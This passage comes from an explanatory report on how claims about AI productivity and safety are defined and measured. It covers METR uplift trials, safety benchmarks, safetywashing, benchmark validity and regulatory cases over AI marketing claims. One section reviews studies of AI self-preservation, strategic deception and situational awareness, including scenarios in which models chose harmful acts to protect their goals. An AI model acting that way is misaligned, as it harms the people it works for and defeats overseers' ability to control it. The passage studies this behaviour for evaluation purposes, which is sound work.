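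METR's wording may have caused the second mistake. It reported "a speedup of -18%", meaning an 18% fall in time, but a negative speedup is literally a slowdown. METR had acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 paper that it used "speedup" loosely. A reader who missed the footnote could easily read the two results as 19% slower and 18% slower.

METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone the same task, so nobody could hold one back. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result measures one AI model against another, so it isn't comparable with the earlier results, which measure AI against no AI. The study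 was also a pilot with a single task.

### Counting code instead of hours

Most earlier studies of AI and programming found gains. Becker and colleagues list what several of them measured, and the differences in measurement partly explain why their own result differs.

| What the researchers measured | Kind of work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a set exercise (two trials) | Tasks written for the study | 56% and 21% faster |
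| Lines of code | Ordinary work | 55% more |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | Ordinary work | 37% more |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | Ordinary work | 26% more |
| Time on tasks defined before the coin toss | Ordinary work | 19% more time |

In the study with the 56% result, programmers built a very basic web server. That task is unlike most programming, and AI models had probably seen many similar examples in training. The studies of ordinary work avoid this problem, but they count things, such as pull requests, that AI can increase without anyone getting more done. A programmer who splits one change into three pull requests triples her measured output.

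Definitions can't explain all the differences in the table, because the studies also differ in their programmers, projects and tools, and most used AI models weaker than GPT-4. METR's figures for code and for tasks are better evidence that the choice of output matters, because they come from the same people doing the same work.

Companies often have only counts of output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. In all of Kwa's economic models, coding agents more than double researchers' output. The models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

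When developers produce more code, other people have more to check. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data did not come from a randomized experiment, so other changes at the companies may have contributed. Still, the pattern matches that of the reopened applications, and a manager who counts only each developer's output would miss it.

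### When AI changes the work people do

People with a new tool start doing different things with their time, which creates another choice. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they now choose to do.
- Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, once they have rearranged their time.

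In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, and 8/6 is a gain of 33%. Her new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, and 12/8 is a gain of 50%. The gain in value depends on how much of each kind of work she needs. METR suggests one possible formula, the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Value rises from 4 to about 5.7 by that formula, or 41%.

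The three measures diverge as AI gets better at some tasks than others. For example, if a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the measures come to 67%, 200% and 124%. METR argues that the value measure will normally fall between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time accordingly, but the programmers in the 2025 trial did not know how much it helped.

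In the extreme case, people do a task only because AI has made it quick, which METR calls a "Cadillac task". If the rail operator's chatbot can write a five-page profile of a candidate in a minute, screeners may produce one for every applicant. Each would have taken an hour by hand, so the chatbot saves 59 minutes per profile, but the profiles have no value if nobody reads them. METR (2026) makes the same point about records of people working with coding agents, where a tenfold time saving on the recorded tasks probably doesn't mean ten times the value.

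Estimates for whole economies have this problem too. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory, who put the productivity gain from the chatbot Claude at about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for tasks that account for 11% of wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. The calculation is 0.11 × ln(5), or about 0.18. But the 80% comes from requests that people chose to give to Claude. A translator may save that much time on a simple letter and very little on a contract, and the estimate applies the same saving to both.

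Surveys can ask about value directly. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. METR expected the speed estimate to be higher than the value estimate, for the reasons above.

Both figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their time, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

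### From saved hours to earnings and profit

A real gain in a worker's output may not show up in her pay or her employer's accounts. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

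The savings of 3% and 56% are shares of different things. If a chatbot halves the time for tasks that fill 6% of the week, it saves 3% of the week. Workers may have become more productive even though the effect on earnings was zero, because the employer may have kept the benefit or the time saved may have been too little to affect anyone's pay. The rail union, which counts time as saved only if screeners work fewer hours, would reach the same conclusion about Denmark as it did at home. The chatbots in the study are several generations old.

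*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, was much more pessimistic, claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. These methods are reasonable for collecting experiences but poor for estimating a percentage for all organisations.

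The other 5% were organisations that had successfully introduced AI tools built for a particular task. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. If a company saved 3% of its staff's time, its users and executives might well not call that effect marked, and the company would then be counted among the 95% with "zero return".

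News reports often turned the claim into "95% of AI pilots fail", which changes the denominator from all organisations to those that ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had succeeded. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 75%, and most of the 95% that had not succeeded had never run one. The headline figure also left out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organisations had deployed.

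In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit. The difference from the MIT report's 5% a year earlier doesn't show that success has risen, because McKinsey asked about any effect, however small, and about AI of every kind. The same company could truthfully answer yes to McKinsey and still count as a failure in the MIT report. Both figures also rely on what people in the companies believe, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

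### Stating a productivity claim in full

Many evaluations of AI agents don't collect the data needed to support a productivity claim. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to April 2025 and recorded what kinds of things each measured.

| What the paper measured | Share of papers |
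|---|---|
| Technical performance, such as accuracy or speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | 53% |
| Human factors, such as trust or fit with people's work | 30% |
| Economic effects, such as time or money saved | 30% |
| Both technical performance and human factors | 15% |
| Anything over a longer period | 5% |

The reviewers were generous, since a paper needed to meet only one of several criteria to count in a category. Even so, 70% of the papers measured no economic effect, and very few could have detected rework that appears weeks later. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues conclude that the industry's productivity claims are premature. Their sample leaves out companies' private evaluations, which may cover more. Caban (2026) notes in *Measurement Without Validity* that the finding is about which dimensions people measure. Many claims lack evidence, but the finding doesn't show that they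 are false.

A randomised trial can have the same gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that researchers may be tempted to measure speed because it is easy to score, and that AI can change the task itself. A report written with AI may read more fluently but be no better reasoned. If researchers score fluency, random assignment will give them what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question", an accurate estimate of AI's effect on fluency.

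The guidelines' sentence pattern for claims includes the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. METR's first result fits this pattern well: "Among 16 experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects, permission to use AI caused an estimated 19% increase (2% to 39%) in the programmer's time per task, compared with no generative AI, between February and June 2025." A claim about newer tools or less experienced programmers would need more evidence.

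The vendor's claim of "30% more productive" is harder to fit into the pattern. To complete the sentence, the vendor would have to name the outcome as applications per screener hour, and a reader could then ask about the managers' time. The pattern has no separate place for whose time counts, so a careless author could still leave it out. The guidelines also haven't yet been tried in practice.

They also require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which is stricter than the standard in most research. METR's interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. By that standard, the slowdown it found was an interesting early result that needed repeating, but many people who quoted it treated it as much stronger evidence.

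### Which disagreements a definition can settle

A shared definition would completely remove some of these disagreements. The vendor's 30% gain and the finance director's 13% fall describe the same screener on the same day. METR's engineer is 33% or 50% faster depending on which workload is the baseline, and reconciling the two figures requires no further measurement.

Results can differ even when studies use the same measure. METR measured time per task in both of its trials, and the estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time to 18% less for the programmers who took part in both. Better tools and more practice with them probably explain some of the change, though the second trial was too unreliable to show how much. In the November pilot, the newer model beat the older one on the same task and the same measure. AI also seems to help people more with unfamiliar work, so an expert and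 a beginner may get opposite results from the same tool.

People can find out which kind of disagreement they have by recalculating both results under one definition and seeing how much of the gap is left. Suppose the rail operator's northern region reports that the tool raised productivity by 30%, and its southern region reports a 13% fall. In both regions, screeners went from 40 applications a day to 52, but the north counted only screeners' hours, while the south also counted managers' hours. The north then checks its managers' diaries and finds they spent one hour a day on reopened cases, so its gain under the south's definition is 16%.

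The gap has shrunk from 43 percentage points to 29, so the definition accounted for about a third of it. The rest is a real difference between one hour of rework and four. The operator can now look for the cause. Perhaps most northern applicants have worked in control rooms and the tool reads their applications correctly, while many southern applicants come from bus and ambulance dispatch and the tool misreads theirs.

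## Safety: checking whether scores track the property they name

Agreeing on the definition of a property doesn't show that a score measures it. Suppose the rail operator's vendor adds a "safety judgement" score for applicants. The vendor clearly defines safety judgement as the ability to spot a hazard and respond correctly under time pressure, and HR and the union both accept the definition. The tool calculates the score from a short essay about an incident the applicant once dealt with.

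The operator gives the essay task to 100 of its current controllers and compares their scores with three other measures. The figures in this example are invented. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

| Compared with | Correlation with the score | What a good measure of safety judgement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in a simulated signal failure | 0.15 | A strong positive correlation |
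| A test of written English | 0.80 | A weak correlation |
| Serious errors at work over the next year | −0.05 | A clear negative correlation |

A score should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence), but this one barely agrees with the simulator. It should differ from measures of other things (discriminant evidence), but it closely follows written English. It should also forecast relevant outcomes (predictive evidence), but it barely forecasts errors. The simulator might be a poor test, so its result alone would be weak evidence. Together, the three results suggest that the score mostly measures how well people write.

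Psychologists have long had names for two mistakes people make with labels like this one. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because they have different names, as "safety judgement" and "written English" do here. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. For example, if the vendor also calls its chatbot "safe" because it refuses to explain how to make a bomb, a board member might take this as further evidence that the tool will help keep trains safe.

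### What safety benchmarks count

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks labelled as safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only for risks the designers already knew about, such as toxic text or familiar tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Another 33 look for new forms of known risks, and only two explore unforeseen failures.

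In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Two chatbots that each fail 2 of 100 tests would both score 98%, even if one swore at the user twice and the other twice gave a working recipe for a poison.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on the designers' own judgement or an AI model's labels, or give no reason. This matters when anyone averages the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, a pair of responses at levels 5 and 1 averages 3, as does a pair at level 3. If level 5 means that someone could die and level 1 means rudeness, few people would call the two pairs equally safe.

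Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand, so they treat their counts as indicative. A benchmark of known risks can measure those risks well. The jingle problem, in which one name is used for different properties, arises when people report the benchmark's result simply as "safety". Only 34% of the benchmarks come with documentation of their blind spots.

### From a refusal rate to a rate of harm

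Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To estimate how often a model would answer such requests in ordinary use, Yu and colleagues propose this formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that ask for a given kind of content. The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

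| Kind of content | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests answered per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about 4 percentage points, but the model would answer nearly ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones because people make far more of them. The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for these two categories, which makes violence look like the larger exposure. The appendix has the correct figures.

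The last column still isn't a rate of harm. The formula assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, and it counts every answer as a failure, including help with a violent scene in a novel. It also counts every refusal as a success, although a flat refusal may leave someone who mentions self-harm worse off. The formula leaves out severity too, and one useful answer to a terrorist could do more damage than all 1,150 answers about sex.

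Harm also depends on what happens after the model answers. Yu and colleagues roughly estimate what copyright violations might cost a service with 1,000 daily users who each make ten queries a day, or about 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries, or 36,500 a year, try to trick the model into copying protected text. The model complies with 0.6% of them, producing 219 violations. If 0.2% of those lead to a legal claim and a typical award is $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year.

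Only the 0.6% comes from the benchmark. Some of the other figures are weak, especially the 1%, which covers attempts to trick a model for any purpose because nobody knows how many concern copyright. But a company that claims its legal risk is low because its model fails only 0.6% of the time is also making unstated assumptions about those figures.

Two systems with the same failure rate can differ greatly in the total harm they might do. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated the total potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is rough because it relies on assumptions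 about who uses which chatbot and how often. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate, while a health department deciding which company to contact first needs the total.

### When a safety score measures general ability

More capable models tend to do better on almost any test, so a developer can raise some safety scores just by training a larger model. In *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks allow it.

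They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. Finally, they calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by capability, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

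| Benchmark | What people use it to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral understanding | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

TruthfulQA scores correlated with general ability about as strongly as mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate with each other (about 0.82), which suggests a jangle. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a developer could not have improved that score just by making a model more capable.

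Whether a measure passes this test can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right on 90% and always says it is 90% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.24, only because it answers more questions correctly.

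In Ren and colleagues' data, models' Brier scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure that isolates calibration error correlated with it at 0.20. Two developers could adopt the same definition of calibration, choose different formulas and reach different conclusions about which model was safer.

Designers' warnings don't always prevent misuse. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, to test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. In its comparison set, the text gives the answer, so a model can do well by reading carefully. Scores on the comparison set had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented results from it as evidence of safety.

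How much a high correlation matters depends on the claim. If a developer says that its safety research made a model more truthful, a correlation of 0.81 with capability suggests that greater capability may explain the gain instead. But a hospital that wants fewer false answers benefits whether the improvement comes from safety research or a larger model. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. Random numbers would have a correlation near zero with capability, so a safety score also needs convergent evidence.

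The correlations come from models that are now more than two years old, and later work questions whether one capability score is enough. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the variation in a table of 84 models' scores on 133 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything beyond general ability. A test of how scores group together and a test of how well they predict held-out scores gave opposite results, so anyone claiming that a benchmark measures something distinct should say which kind of test supports the claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends reporting capability and safety separately instead of combining them in a single safety score.

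### When tests with the same name disagree

If two benchmarks measure the same skill, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions on a chosen topic. For topics that already had a dedicated benchmark, they ranked eight models on that benchmark and again on the questions the tool found.

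They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight models make 28 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 21 and disagree on seven, tau is (21 − 7)/28 = 0.5.

The rankings agreed well on some topics and reversed on others. Models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice benchmark about Hinduism ranked near the bottom when they had to choose the best ending for passages on the same subject. Diddee and colleagues checked whether small samples could explain these reversals by ranking the models on random subsets of the original benchmark. Those rankings were mostly stable, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversals.

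The questions suggested some causes. In one "puzzle" benchmark, a model has to count the coloured objects on a desk, while in another it has to advise someone who has never done a crossword. These tasks require different skills, which makes "puzzle-solving" a jingle, a single name for different things. Other benchmarks differed in their scoring, or one tested knowledge and the other tested its use. The judges also had trouble agreeing on which questions belonged to a topic. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29 for this set.

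Tests with a broad name can also cover parts of their subject thinly. When Diddee and colleagues searched for tests of writing functions in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 10% for Go, another programming language. A company whose staff write Go would therefore learn little from a high score for "coding".

Different rankings don't always mean different constructs, though. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) dropped eight of its 56 benchmarks before comparing the rest. Four barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and the other four depended too much on question format.

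Models may also have had more practice at one test than another. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics benchmarks ranked models much more consistently once each model had trained on the task. The rankings after training are better for comparing the models' underlying ability, but the rankings before training are more useful to a buyer who will use a model as it comes, because the model's unfamiliarity with the task will affect its work too.

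### Which constructs get confused in tests for loss of control

Mistaken labels matter more when the property is dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation.

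They adapted the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues and rated construct validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". For the top rating, a study had to define the property precisely and measure the core of that property rather than surface behaviour. Its results had to agree with other measures, or its authors had to acknowledge that none existed. It also had to distinguish the property from similar ones and address other explanations, such as the model memorising answers or merely following the prompt.

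Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings of construct validity. Seven were "reasonable", 15 were "proceed with caution" and three were "insufficient".

Situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, was especially hard to separate from memory. A model that recognises a test may have worked out that someone is evaluating it, or it may have seen the questions during training. Self-preservation was hard to separate from role-play and following instructions. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. A model that chose the harmful act may have been acting to preserve itself, or it may have been solving the problem the scenario set.

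The ratings are uncertain. Three raters scored each study, and the majority rating was used. Only one of the seven "reasonable" ratings was unanimous. Across all three kinds of validity in the review, the raters' agreement (kappa) was 0.24. That figure understates their agreement because most of the ratings were "caution". A statistic designed for lopsided ratings gave 0.67. But the choice of a strict or lenient rater could change a conclusion. The evidence on situational awareness went from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under lenient scoring.

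Those labels could easily mislead. Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible", which many readers would take to mean "unlikely". They mean that some evidence supports the risk but has serious limitations, and they state that they are not estimating a probability. The studies also tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the evidence against situational awareness is of little use for judging current models.

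### When prediction is enough

Some researchers think a benchmark can be useful without measuring a named property, as long as it ranks models reliably or predicts something people care about. Moritz Hardt argues for rankings in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also tended to do well on the much larger ImageNet. When researchers built ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet, and trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Their accuracy scores did not carry over, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

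A stable ranking can support a claim such as "model A will sort our photographs better than model B" without anyone defining "visual understanding", but it can't show that either model is good enough. Suppose chatbot A gives unsafe advice on 2% of benchmark questions and in 8% of real conversations, while chatbot B does so in 4% and 12%. The benchmark ranks them correctly, but an operator with a 5% limit would approve both based on their benchmark results, and both would exceed that limit in use.

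*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts Hardt's evidence about ranking but denies that it establishes benchmarks as measuring instruments or justifies broad comparisons between models and people. Hardt acknowledges that language models have weakened the case for relying on benchmark rankings. Developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Current benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

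A score that predicts real outcomes can support stronger claims. Suppose the rail operator finds that controllers who score below 40 in the simulator make four times as many serious errors in their first year as other controllers. It could then use the simulator in hiring without knowing whether the score reflects attention, experience or calm. Cronbach and Meehl likewise accepted not knowing what a test measures if people use it only to predict sweating.

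The operator should still check whether the simulator provides any new information. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term "incremental validity" for what a test adds to more general indicators. If years of experience predict errors just as well, the operator doesn't need the simulator. Predicting other test scores is much weaker evidence than predicting outcomes. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes a way to estimate a model's missing benchmark scores from its existing ones, and warns that the method will also accurately predict scores on a badly made benchmark.

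If the operator doesn't know why a score works, it also can't tell when the score will stop working. If the operator installs a new signalling system, for example, last year's results may no longer apply, and it would have to collect another year of errors to find out. A good account of what the simulator measures might let it judge sooner.

Developers can't check loss-of-control scores against outcomes, because there are no past disasters to compare them with and waiting for one would be unacceptable. A claim that a model is unlikely to escape its developers' control therefore has to rest on a definition of the property, evidence that different tests of it agree, and evidence that those tests aren't measuring obedience or memory instead.

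Even when outcomes are recorded, the records may not match what happened, as with the arrest records used to evaluate COMPAS. If the operator counts "serious errors" from reports that controllers file, a score that seems to predict few errors may only predict few reports.

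## Keeping definitions attached to claims in reports, contracts and law

Most people who act on a deployment claim read a summary, a sales page or a contract rather than the evaluator's report, and each of these leaves something out. The table shows the rail operator's figure for time saved as it passes through four invented documents.

| Document | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report | In one round of 1,000 applications, the tool cut staff time from 200 hours to 170, including checking and training. Staff did other work in the freed time. The figure excludes applicants' time. | Nothing yet |
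| Summary for the board | The tool saves 15% of staff time. | The single round, the use of the freed time, the applicants |
| Vendor's sales page | Cuts screening time by up to 50%. | The checking and training |
| Contract with the next buyer | The supplier's tool will materially improve productivity. | The amount, the comparison, the period and who measures |

Nobody has written anything plainly false. The vendor gets its 50% by timing only the first decision on each application. If the next buyer signs the contract and then finds that a round takes 210 hours, the vendor can produce its decision times and say that productivity has improved. The sales page may not help the buyer either, because many contracts state that earlier promises are not part of the agreement.

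The buyer could instead insist on a clause like this: "Staff time per 1,000 applications, as defined in Annex A, will be at least 10% below the 200 hours recorded in March. Both parties will calculate it from the same time records after every round, and an accountant whom both accept will settle any difference." The annex should contain the definition itself rather than a link to the vendor's website, which the vendor can edit.

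Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests that anyone reading a claim about AI ask what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. On the sales page, the claim is about screening time but the test was about first decisions, so they don't match. A reader can discover this only if someone has kept a record of the test where the reader can find it. Journalists can also drop a qualification, as they did when they reported 95% of organisations as 95% of AI pilots.

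### Reports that carry the definition

*Evaluation Cards* proposes a standard record that would keep this information beside the score. The format is based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers, selected from 748 screened, that proposed practices or reporting standards for AI evaluation. It follows an evaluation from design to publication. The first group of items covers goals, "tested constructs" and context, so a complete record would define the construct before giving any results.

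The format also shows which test a score came from. In one example, the full record shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 is its accuracy on the advanced section of one benchmark, MATH-500, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The short version, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", sounds like a result for a whole family of mathematics tests.

Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language summary. The summary has fixed fields for what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use, so the caveat is harder to lose than one in an appendix. But the summary reduces the scoring method to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher". People who tried the cards in interviews generally liked them, but the designers have not yet systematically tested whether the cards help readers understand the results better.

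When the designers filled in the cards automatically for 635 public benchmarks, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information needed, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Nearly all the benchmarks had scores, but most lacked documentation.

This may overstate how often benchmark designers neglect definitions. The software relied on existing documentation cards and found them for only 211 of the benchmarks, so it would have missed a definition that appeared only in a paper. It also couldn't measure quality, so it counted a field as filled even if the definition was poor.

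Readers rarely have a second report to check the first against. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the designers' 5% threshold. Some of the gaps could be due to chance, because the comparison ignored sampling error.

Publishing a test's questions can partly make up for a missing definition. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every question, response and score whenever law and ethics allow. A reader who can see the questions in a "reasoning" test can work out what its designers meant by reasoning. The rail operator couldn't publish its applicants' records, so its readers would still depend on the written definition.

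Official guidance also puts the definition first. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft begins with setting an evaluation's objectives, then covers choosing benchmarks. The practices are voluntary, however, and a sales team can ignore the objectives when it quotes the score.

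### A "severe hallucination rate" in Texas

Some regulators have acted against companies over this kind of claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI model has made up. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company and described its figures as likely inaccurate.

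The advertised rate depends heavily on what counts as "severe". Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers check 100,000 summaries, find hallucinations in 2,000 of them and class the hallucination in one of those as severe. The severe hallucination rate is 0.001%, but 2% of summaries contain a hallucination. If each summary has 20 statements and the company divides by the number of statements instead of summaries, the severe rate falls to 0.00005%. A hospital would need to know who decided what was severe, and whether a wrong dose that a nurse noticed in time would count.

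The settlement requires Pieces to publish a definition and calculation method with any metric it advertises about its AI's output. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's known limitations. The settlement doesn't define "severe" or set a maximum rate, so Pieces can keep its own definition as long as buyers can see it.

Pieces denies wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. A settlement of this kind doesn't prove either side right, though someone who read only the press release might think Texas had proved the figure false.

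### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision Technologies sold facial recognition software for home security systems. The *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, alleges that the company's website claimed "Zero gender or racial bias" and that the company had no testing to support this. IntelliVision had submitted its software to NIST, whose results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

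The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to bring the case without agreeing on a definition of bias. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) declined to choose one, writing that unequal error rates were not necessarily the only or best definition. Other definitions might consider whether the developers intended to discriminate, how carefully they had tried to avoid disparities, or whether the disparities reflected real differences.

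Ferguson supported the charge anyway, because IntelliVision had used the word without saying what it meant. In his view, the company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation consumers might give its claim. One such interpretation was equal rates of false positives and false negatives, which the software didn't have. He relied on FTC policy from 1984, which makes a seller liable if a claim has several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false.

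This approach would make an undefined claim of fairness especially risky for the rail operator's vendor. Its tool treated the two groups of applicants equally by some measures and unequally by others, as any realistic tool will when base rates differ. If buyers could reasonably take "unbiased" to refer to any of these measures, the vendor couldn't substantiate the word on its own, however good the tool was. The vendor could still defend a claim that names one measure and defines "qualified".

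No court has tested Ferguson's reasoning in this case. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the other commissioners did not sign his statement.

The settlement also leaves "bias" undefined. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how its software performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company may claim "lack of bias" only if it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It must keep records of the testing methods, the images used, the number of people in them and any evidence that contradicts the results.

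The order requires the company to keep evidence for the FTC, and the Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain its metrics to buyers. A buyer would benefit from both. New York City's Local Law 144 went further by setting a formula, although auditors still disagreed about how to use it.

The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53% accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test where half the texts are by AI. Workado had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing, so even an accurate figure for essays would have misled someone who wanted to check product reviews.

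A wider legal dispute now centres on "accuracy". *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which the FTC proposed in July 2026. An executive order had told the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter an AI model's truthful outputs. The answer could depend on how people define truth. For example, a hiring tool that rejects the 15 former dispatchers accurately predicts what experienced screeners would do but is wrong about who can handle a signal failure.

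### AGI in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft

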